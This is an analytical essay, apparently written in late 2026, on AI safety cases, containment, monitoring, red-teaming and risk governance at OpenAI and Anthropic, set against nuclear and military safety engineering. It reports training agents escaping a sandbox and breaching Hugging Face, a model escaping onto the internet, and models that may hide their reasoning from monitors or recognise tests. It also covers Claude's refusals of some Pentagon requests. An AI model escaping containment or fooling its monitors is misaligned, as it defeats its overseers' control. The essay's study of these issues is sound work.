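For containment, the team has to show that it has secured the sandbox and the computers around it. It attacks them repeatedly, using partly trained versions of the model, and closes the gaps it finds. It stores the agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. For monitoring, it needs a system that catches nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, even if it also raises false alarms. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

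Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The senior leader responsible for the run is accountable for the case, and this counts in their performance review. Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is sound.

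If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must activate a plan to pause every run that depends on the argument. After a serious incident, OpenAI expects researchers to look for the cause by repeating parts of the training with changes, and it expects the company to publish what they find.

Several of these steps borrow from earlier safety programmes, whether or not OpenAI had particular ones in mind. The dissent report serves the same purpose as Bloomfield and Rushby's defeaters. The vetoes resemble those of SUBSAFE's three authorities. Transcripts that nobody can alter are close to the Navy's objective quality evidence, and they would have made fraud like Elaine Thomas's harder. The pause plan follows the rule that a safety case must be rechecked when conditions change.

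Engineers' methods suit containment best, because a sandbox is an ordinary computer system with a known design, and an analyst can draw a fault tree for an escape. The alignment argument is harder, because the model changes throughout the run and nobody can inspect its parts the way an engineer inspects a weld. OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A team can therefore satisfy the current guidelines with documents that fall short of a safety case in the engineering sense. The guidelines also don't cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company, whereas most engineering safety cases are about finished systems in use.

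Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it did everything on the list, but he doubted that the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He thought a model's attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. The armed bombs of 1962 support this view because they never counted as an accident.

### Does the monitoring work?

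OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring in place. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since the engineers knew about the incident when they built the system.

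On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to escape onto the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can cut off a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Noticing a problem now takes longer than stopping the model, and 18 minutes is a long time for software that can act many times a second.

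By November OpenAI had made safety cases part of its training process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's wider approach under the heading of "defense in depth", a term the nuclear industry also uses. The layers are the model's alignment, the sandbox, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring.

As in a reactor, layers of safety measures protect less if they fail together. OpenAI monitors its models partly by having other models read their reasoning. A model that had learned to hide its intentions would defeat both this monitoring and its alignment training. Sandboxes and limits on internet access are more independent because they work the same way whatever the model intends.

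OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, around the beginning of October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they mention that the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, a problem whose cause Korbak had worked on finding. Wang had helped to lead the safety-case programme, so her dismissal raised the question of how free staff would feel to write a blunt dissent report. The three argued that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the dismissals. An outsider cannot settle who is right, but if staff believe that objecting is risky, even mistakenly, that belief can damage a dissent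 procedure.

David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also left around this time. He thought the company's culture mattered more than any missing rule. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wanted AI laboratories to be more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with redundant systems that stop one person's error from becoming a disaster.

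### Anthropic's claims and sub-claims

Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing an argument in the form that safety engineers use. Its 2025 policy, as summarised in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), called for an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), whose title recalls Haddon-Cave's "risk cases", divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims.

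Anthropic claims that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour without the company's knowledge is very unlikely. It gives four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models had, and its tests of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only a judgement that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic relies on all four together.

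That is reasonable if the arguments could not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each of four checks would miss a misaligned model half the time. If the misses are independent, all four checks miss it one time in 16. If the model can recognise tests and fools every check whenever it fools one, all four miss it half the time. Treating such checks as independent is the error Boeing's analysts warned about when one fault appears in several branches of a fault tree. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

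Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. In an event tree, the absence of misalignment would be a strong first barrier and the safeguards a weak second one. If "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the safeguards cut the risk by little more than half, so nearly all the reassurance comes from the claim that the misalignment does not exist.

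Anthropic also explicitly claims that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. Many engineering safety cases leave that assumption unstated, although WASH-1400 admitted that it could not prove its own. Anthropic's report includes a review of the argument by the company's own model, Claude. This review may catch mistakes, but it is hardly an independent check on whether Anthropic's models can be trusted. As thezvi noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR has questioned the company's method while agreeing that the risk is low.

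Safety engineers have begun to take part in this work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on safety assurance and law at the University of York, where Tim Kelly worked, to reconsider the foundations of AI safety cases. It keeps the engineers' condition that a system be acceptably safe *in a given context*. This is probably the most demanding part of the definition for a general-purpose model. The Nimrod's safety case failed partly because the aircraft acquired one new use, and users find new uses for a chatbot every day. A developer can narrow the context, as OpenAI does when it argues only about a training run in a particular sandbox, but each new context then needs its own argument.

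### Red-teaming

The Drell panel wanted its Red Teams to challenge a nuclear weapon's whole design and to have the authority to press their objections. Sandia's adversary teams had the narrower task of attacking a weapon's controls.

AI companies usually use "red-teaming" in something like Sandia's sense. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* uses it to mean looking for "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to give help it should refuse. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find them. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for testing the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the bounty's participants combined. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal met in October.

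This is a clearer measure of success than most red teams have, but it shows only that the system is at least as good as a few hundred hunters, not how many jailbreaks both have missed. Engineers can roughly estimate that number from the overlap between two searches. If, for example, the system finds 40 jailbreaks and the hunters find 30, with 20 in common, the system has found two-thirds of the hunters' jailbreaks. If it also found two-thirds of all those that exist, there are 60 in total. The two searches have found 50 between them, so ten remain. The estimate is too low if some jailbreaks are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone, which seems likely.

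OpenAI uses the word for attacks on its sandboxes as well as on its models. Letting a partly trained model try to break out of a sandbox resembles what Sandia did, except that the model testing the sandbox is also the attacker the sandbox is meant to contain.

This kind of red-teaming lacks the authority that the Drell panel wanted. A hunter who finds a jailbreak gets a reward but cannot delay a release. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI moved closer to what the panel wanted by signing agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments are to complement its safety cases. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company testing four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such subversion.

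Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms under which Apollo will assess OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors can embarrass the company, which a bounty hunter cannot do, but OpenAI still decides whether to go ahead.

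### Who accepts the remaining risk

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The newer governance framework requires OpenAI to write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning, which is good engineering practice. The framework also makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for oversight under European rules.

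In 2025, *All the lab's AI safety plans* described similar arrangements at the other two companies. Anthropic would refer high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. Google DeepMind set "alert thresholds", test results meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous ability. When a model reached a threshold, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council would review and approve a response plan.

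Under MIL-STD-882E, the decision likewise stays inside the organisation that wants the system, but more senior officials decide on larger risks and the users have a say. None of the three companies gives a comparable say to the people who would be harmed. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule their advisory group on a release, which no SUBSAFE manager could do. The vetoes in the September statement are stronger, but they apply only to training.

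Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it could not provide adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026 with the policy's third version. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the change among actions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This commitment is much weaker than the old one, which a single model with inadequate safeguards could trigger. He accepts that the risks can never be zero but thinks the right choices can make them "very small", though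 he gives no figure.

The case for the change is that a pause by one careful company might do little except hand the lead to a less careful one. Similar reasoning kept the Hanford reactors running while the Cold War lasted. But a competitor's progress does not make a model safer. A limit that moves with the competition is a strategic judgment in which risk is one consideration among several, rather than a threshold of acceptable risk in the engineering sense. After the change, Anthropic still delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, though it said the decision was unconnected with any safety incident.

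OpenAI's answer to the problem of competition is to set thresholds for the whole industry. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one, and the first would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI wants to locate the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

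(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower one.

Perplexity is an even less direct measure of risk than OpenAI's tiers, because it does not refer to any dangerous ability. It is attractive because it is a single number that developers can track during training. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out serious difficulties. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

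The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. OpenAI holds that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, much as Rasmussen's team held that society should decide whether reactor risks were acceptable. Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have started on a narrower arrangement, a joint standards body that they plan to form by early 2027.

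## Whether AI companies have emptied safety language of its meaning

An engineer who reads that an AI company has written a safety case may expect more than the company has done. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West think this difference is dangerous. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, where Khlaaf, a safety engineer, is chief AI scientist. In 2025 they accused AI companies and some "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism". By this they meant replacing established methods and terms with vaguer ones, so that armed forces can adopt AI sooner but with a lower standard of safety.

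### The argument and its premises

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- During the Cold War, risk analysts, above all Chauncey Starr, worked out thresholds that society accepted. Engineers have judged dangerous technology against them ever since.
- Elected representatives, regulators and experts settled those thresholds through democratic deliberation. Engineers estimated the risks but did not decide which ones were acceptable.
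- AI companies now decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and they explain their decisions in engineers' terms whose meaning they have changed.
- The companies and their allies justify the hurry by pointing to an arms race with China.
- Buyers, especially armed forces, may therefore believe that an AI system meets the old standards when it does not.

Khlaaf and West conclude that governments should bring together legislators, judges and civil society to set risk thresholds for AI. They argue that armed forces should meanwhile keep to their established standards, even under pressure to move faster.

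The premise about democracy comes from Starr, who held that an engineer's role in a democracy ends with estimating the risk. He also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. The first adds up the days of disability, so one person disabled for a year counts the same as 365 people disabled for a day each. The second gives each further day of one person's disability more weight than the last. If each person's total rises with the square of the number of days, for instance, the one person counts for 365², or 133,225 units, and the 365 people together count for 365. Starr thought autocratic governments and military organisations tend to use the first method, while democracies use a mixture.

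The weakest step in Khlaaf and West's paper is the inference that letting military aims drive AI policy moves the United States towards an autocratic way of weighing risk. How a government weighs risk does not show whether it is autocratic, because a dictator could strictly protect each individual and a parliament could vote to minimise total deaths.

### Who chose the older thresholds

By the time Starr published his article on acceptable risk in 1969, Pugsley had treated an accident rate as a design target, van Dantzig had calculated an acceptable chance of flooding, and Farmer had drawn his curve. Khlaaf and West are wrong to credit Starr with the first risk analysis frameworks, but who came first matters much less to their argument than who chose the thresholds.

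Officials chose the limits on acceptable risk for nuclear weapons without asking the people who lived near the bases. The weapon agencies agreed among themselves on one in a million, and the Walske letter of 1968 settled what the figure applied to. MIL-STD-882E does not set a fixed limit, because a sufficiently senior official can accept any risk in its matrix.

Civil nuclear power fits the premise better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986 after several years of debate. But that was 29 years after the government first estimated what a reactor accident could do, and critics had spent much of that time forcing officials to discuss the risks openly.

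Khlaaf and West's one example of a threshold from this period weakens their argument. In 1981 Starr recommended that any person's risk of death from a nuclear plant should be at most one in 10,000 a year, with a design target of one in 100 million. The NRC's goal for prompt deaths, about one in 1.6 million a year, is some 160 times stricter than his upper limit and 60 times looser than his target. Starr, who had worked to commercialise nuclear power, was recommending how much risk the public should accept, which by his own account was not an engineer's job.

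The arms race also influenced safety decisions during the Cold War. It kept the Hanford reactors running and led Minuteman's designers to accept a safety switch that armed itself when its control system failed. Khlaaf and West may be right that Starr resisted using the arms race to justify risk, but the weapons programmes often used it that way, so their history is more useful as a warning about arms races than as a model for handling one.

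The democratic premise holds in a narrower form, because contractors in the weapons programmes did not make the final decision on acceptable risk. Boeing calculated the probability of an accidental launch because its Air Force contract required it to. At Hanford, General Electric had to answer to a government committee, though the committee could only advise. These officials often had interests of their own, but Congress could question them, and in 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. By contrast, an AI company usually builds the model, estimates the risk and accepts it. The policies that METR compared all rely on capability thresholds that the companies wrote themselves.

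### What the borrowed terms have lost

Khlaaf and West's clearest example of a changed term comes from Google DeepMind, which proposed to set a "robustness target" on the basis of a safety case. In engineering, the target comes first, and the safety case is the argument that the system meets it. A developer who derives the target from the safety case can always make the two agree.

Khlaaf and West also object to the term "red-teaming". In computer security, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI companies mostly use the term for trying inputs until a model produces something harmful, which Khlaaf and West think engineers would call stress testing. But the term had more than one meaning before AI companies used it, as the Drell panel's much broader Red Teams show.

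The critics are sometimes imprecise too. They present safety integrity levels as examples of risk thresholds, but an engineer needs a risk threshold before choosing a level.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in the field that developed safety cases, reached a similar conclusion about them in 2026. In one published outline of an AI safety case, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Another paper proposed turning safety cases into fixed standards, although regulators adopted safety cases partly to avoid such standards.

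Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers usually start the safety case when the model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions throughout its development, and throwing birds at the finished engine is only one check among many. A developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing alarming has done only the equivalent of the bird test. They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by their success in other industries, but this justification no longer applies if the researchers leave out the methods behind that success.

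OpenAI's statement of September 2026 partly answers this, since it requires a team to complete its argument before a training run starts. But it covers only training, and Feakins and colleagues had warned against splitting a safety case into separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next.

Khlaaf and West think the new usage has political effects too. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building, and mentioned "reliable power plants", which depend on safety engineering. Khlaaf and West argue that talk of hypothetical dangers from AI has separated the word "safety" from such ordinary uses and made it easy to dismiss. This is plausible, though a politician who wants fewer rules might have said the same about any kind of safety.

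### The case for a broader vocabulary

AI companies can reply that the older methods assume a system with a stated purpose. Everyone knows what a relief valve is for, so an analyst can ask what happens when it sticks. A general-purpose model may write a poem, a tax return and malware, so no list of its uses would be complete. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, accepts that this makes risk analysis much harder. He adds that developers often deliberately avoid naming a purpose, and that a hospital or ministry that has a purpose in mind usually cannot examine the model or its training data.

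Khlaaf and West answer that nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle. Aviation authorities approve a particular design against particular requirements, and an assessor can likewise examine a model in one stated use, or in several uses with different thresholds. This is a good answer for a military buyer, who knows what the model will be used for. It helps less with dangers that arise before anyone buys the model, such as its theft or its escape during training. In those cases the model's environment is the developer's own computers, and the developer has to make the case that the model is safe.

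Methods designed for random failures do not suit deliberate misuse. Yet if AI companies limited "safety" to unintended harm, the word would not cover most of the dangers in their policies. Khlaaf and West reply that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and computer crime, and that it belongs to security. Habli makes the same distinction, treating unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event.

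The distinction is useful because the two kinds of harm call for different evidence. Sandia dealt with both and kept them separate in its documents. An AI company could do the same under any heading, provided it said which kind of harm each claim covered.

The hardest case is a model that pursues its own aims. In 2025 Khlaaf and West dismissed this as the "speculative ascription of autonomy" to models. Since then, OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems, so engineers can now record such an escape as a hazard that has occurred. Khlaaf and West's definition of safety covers this hazard, because it includes harm that arises from a system's intent as well as from its faults. Nobody has a failure rate for intentions, but engineers do not need one to use Leveson's method of asking when a command would be dangerous.

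Some researchers deny that "safety" ever had a single correct meaning. Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He notes that system safety began with physical damage and later took in psychological and environmental harm, so extending it to discrimination or misinformation would follow precedent. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, calls AI safety the newest chapter in systems safety. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University and visiting researcher at Google, had reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety with Balint Gyevnar. Very few dealt explicitly with human extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a practical remedy.

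The review is good evidence that published research is more varied and practical than Khlaaf and West imply. It is weaker evidence about the companies, whose policies are not peer-reviewed papers, and it covers nothing after November 2023. Kasirzadeh also shares much of Khlaaf and West's concern, since she thinks a focus on extinction has pushed aside engineers who are already repairing unreliable systems.

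Khlaaf and West object to the name "safety case" in military work because an officer may take it to mean that the system meets a defence standard. They don't object to every new use of older methods. Khlaaf helped to write a hazard analysis for code-writing models in 2022, and both accept that structured arguments can serve purposes other than safety.

Safety engineers have often borrowed and altered methods too. Rasmussen's team adapted its event trees from business decision trees, and the Ministry of Defence took the safety case from civil industry. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed adapting the safety case again. But the Nimrod's safety case shows that even people who know a method well can go on using its name when their version no longer serves its purpose.

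### Who should decide now

Two of Khlaaf and West's conclusions hold despite these objections, and neither depends on whether Cold War officials consulted anyone. The first is that a company that profits from releasing a model should not be the only judge of the risk that other people must bear. The second is that a familiar safety term is not evidence that a model is safe, so a buyer has to ask which use of the model the company analysed, what threshold it applied and who accepted the remaining risk.

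The history does not support the stronger claim that society had agreed on thresholds that AI companies then abandoned. No existing figure can be applied directly to a language model. Khlaaf and West acknowledge that setting thresholds for AI may take years or decades, and they do not explain how to judge the models companies release in the meantime.

Habli also regards acceptable risk as a social decision. He wants the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, to take part in the decision and to see how the benefits and risks are distributed. That requires someone to state the risks first. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligence to end in disaster, invites AI companies that consider the chance of catastrophe acceptably low to put numbers on their beliefs so that others can criticise those beliefs.

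The demand fits Starr's division of labour, in which developers estimate and others decide. It also shows that Khlaaf and West were wrong to treat concern about extinction as mainly an excuse for speed. Many of the people who are most afraid of AI want companies to slow down. A published probability of catastrophe would still be mostly judgment, like the experts' "one in a million" of 1957, and readers could easily mistake it for a measurement.

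### Military use of AI models

In the armed forces, confusion about what "safe" means could quickly lead to deaths. By the end of 2024 OpenAI was working with Anduril, an American weapons maker, and Anthropic had partnered with the software company Palantir to supply its model Claude for intelligence and defence work. The Pentagon had set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate such models. Khlaaf and West criticise it for testing general capabilities instead of applying military safety standards. A new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" followed. A year earlier the Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities".

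Khlaaf and West's most serious example is Israel's war in Gaza. They report that Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although such models perform poorly in Arabic, and that the results could feed into other systems that recommended targets. Errors accumulate across these steps, as in Lusser's law. For example, if a translation is correct 95 per cent of the time, and an identification and a location are each correct 90 per cent of the time, all three are correct only 77 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. One algorithm estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile-phone data but did not account for children without phones.

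Older methods suit this kind of use fairly well. A translation has a definite purpose, and people can check the few thousand translations needed to support a claim that the error rate is below one in 1,000. The tests would have to use real battlefield recordings, and someone would have to repeat them whenever the supplier changed the model.

Khlaaf and West argue that making fewer mistakes than a human analyst does not make a model safe enough, because models fail in different and less predictable ways. Another problem is that all copies of one model may misread the same phrase, whereas human analysts make different mistakes. This is a common-cause failure, which an average error rate would not reveal.

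The military standards that Khlaaf and West want to preserve would address only part of their objection. A safety engineer can treat it as a mishap if a model picks out the wrong house, but MIL-STD-882E gives no way to rate the harm if a commander attacks the intended house knowing that a family is inside. Khlaaf and West therefore also appeal to international humanitarian law, the rules that limit how armies may fight, and ask whose safety a threshold should protect.

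### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon argued publicly about limits on the use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses", and in March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

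The Pentagon was worried about Claude refusing requests. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude declining some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that Anthropic later resolved these problems.

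The two sides cared about different properties of the same system. A refusal is a failure of reliability, like a dud bomb, whereas helping to kill the wrong person is a failure of safety. Bomb designers faced the same conflict, but they had a numerical limit to design towards. Neither "all lawful uses" nor "not reliable enough" sets a limit on how often a model may make a mistake.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage government systems, and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld another designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic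 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but other federal agencies may still use it.

The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. A safety engineer would also worry about updates and would want the Pentagon to test a fixed version and control every change to it.

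MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials, including former intelligence director Avril Haines, asked the full court to reconsider. They argued that Hegseth announced the designation four days before making the formal finding, so the reasons came after the decision. They also warned that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

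Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the rehearing request on 18 November. Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse (2026) thought in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case.

The Pentagon understood Anthropic's restrictions and wanted them removed, so the dispute does not support the fear that buyers will mistake a company's vocabulary for compliance. The dispute also poses a problem for the view that technologists should only estimate risks, because here the technologists set the stricter limit and officials of an elected government rejected it.

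Considering Anthropic's two restrictions separately reduces the difficulty. A manufacturer that says its product has not been shown to work for some use is making an engineering judgement, and a government that overrules it should have to produce better evidence. Whether to allow mass surveillance is a question about rights, which testing the model cannot settle. Under Khlaaf and West's principle, that decision belongs to legislatures and courts, and neither a company nor a defence secretary is a good substitute for them.

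### Nuclear rules since 2025

The nuclear standards that Khlaaf and West hold up as an example are changing too, partly because of AI. In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, decide licence applications by fixed deadlines and adopt "science-based radiation limits". He wants to quadruple American nuclear power as data centres push up demand for electricity.

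AI Now's criticism of the AI industry also applies here. In the institute's 2025 paper, Khlaaf and West argued that appeals to a technological race were weakening standards that had served the country well. They also argued that military and civilian safety standards influence each other, so a lower threshold in one field can spread to the other. But an elected president ordered the nuclear changes, and the NRC invited public comment on several of them. A democratic process can loosen rules as well as tighten them, so people who want strict thresholds have to argue for them separately.

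The most fundamental proposal concerns radiation. For 50 years operators have had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) and below fixed limits. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reports that the NRC wants to drop ALARA and keep the limits. Operators would have to take stronger precautions as doses approached the limits. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. In August Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reported that the NRC was preparing to go ahead.

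The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the change makes the rules clearer without lowering standards, and that designers of small reactors could work faster if they knew the exact requirements. Stevens had also preferred a fixed threshold at Sandia. The NRC also says that its limits are well below the doses associated with health effects, but research links higher doses to a higher risk of cancer. If a plant's workers now receive a tenth of the permitted dose, and their risk is proportional to the dose, it could rise tenfold without the plant exceeding the limit.

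In the autumn of 2026 the NRC also finished a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse test data from reactors demonstrated by the energy and defence departments. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor company Valar Atomics, consider the ordinary licensing route slow and expensive. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, some opponents feared that secret military data would escape civilian scrutiny and that military reactors might meet different risk thresholds.

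Reusing good data is sensible. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* notes that applicants must identify every difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. As with a safety case, results from a remote army base apply to a town only if someone checks that the reasoning still holds. On 23 November the NRC issued guidance on such applications, which The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) describes as voluntary.

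Checking takes experienced people, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "the very senior, most experienced folks" had left. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts.

Opponents of a reactor will have less time to make their case. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that a rule published on 3 November sets strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings, and that the most complex will usually follow an 18-month schedule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dropped two proposals that would have made objecting harder. One would have restricted representation by non-lawyers, and the other would have made objectors argue the merits of an objection before the NRC had agreed to hear it.

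On 17 November the NRC also narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose members had recognised the China syndrome in 1966. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee will focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It will no longer review the NRC's safety research every three years, and it will lose its right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, which lets members spend their time on new designs. The NRC expects to save less than $400,000 a year. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.
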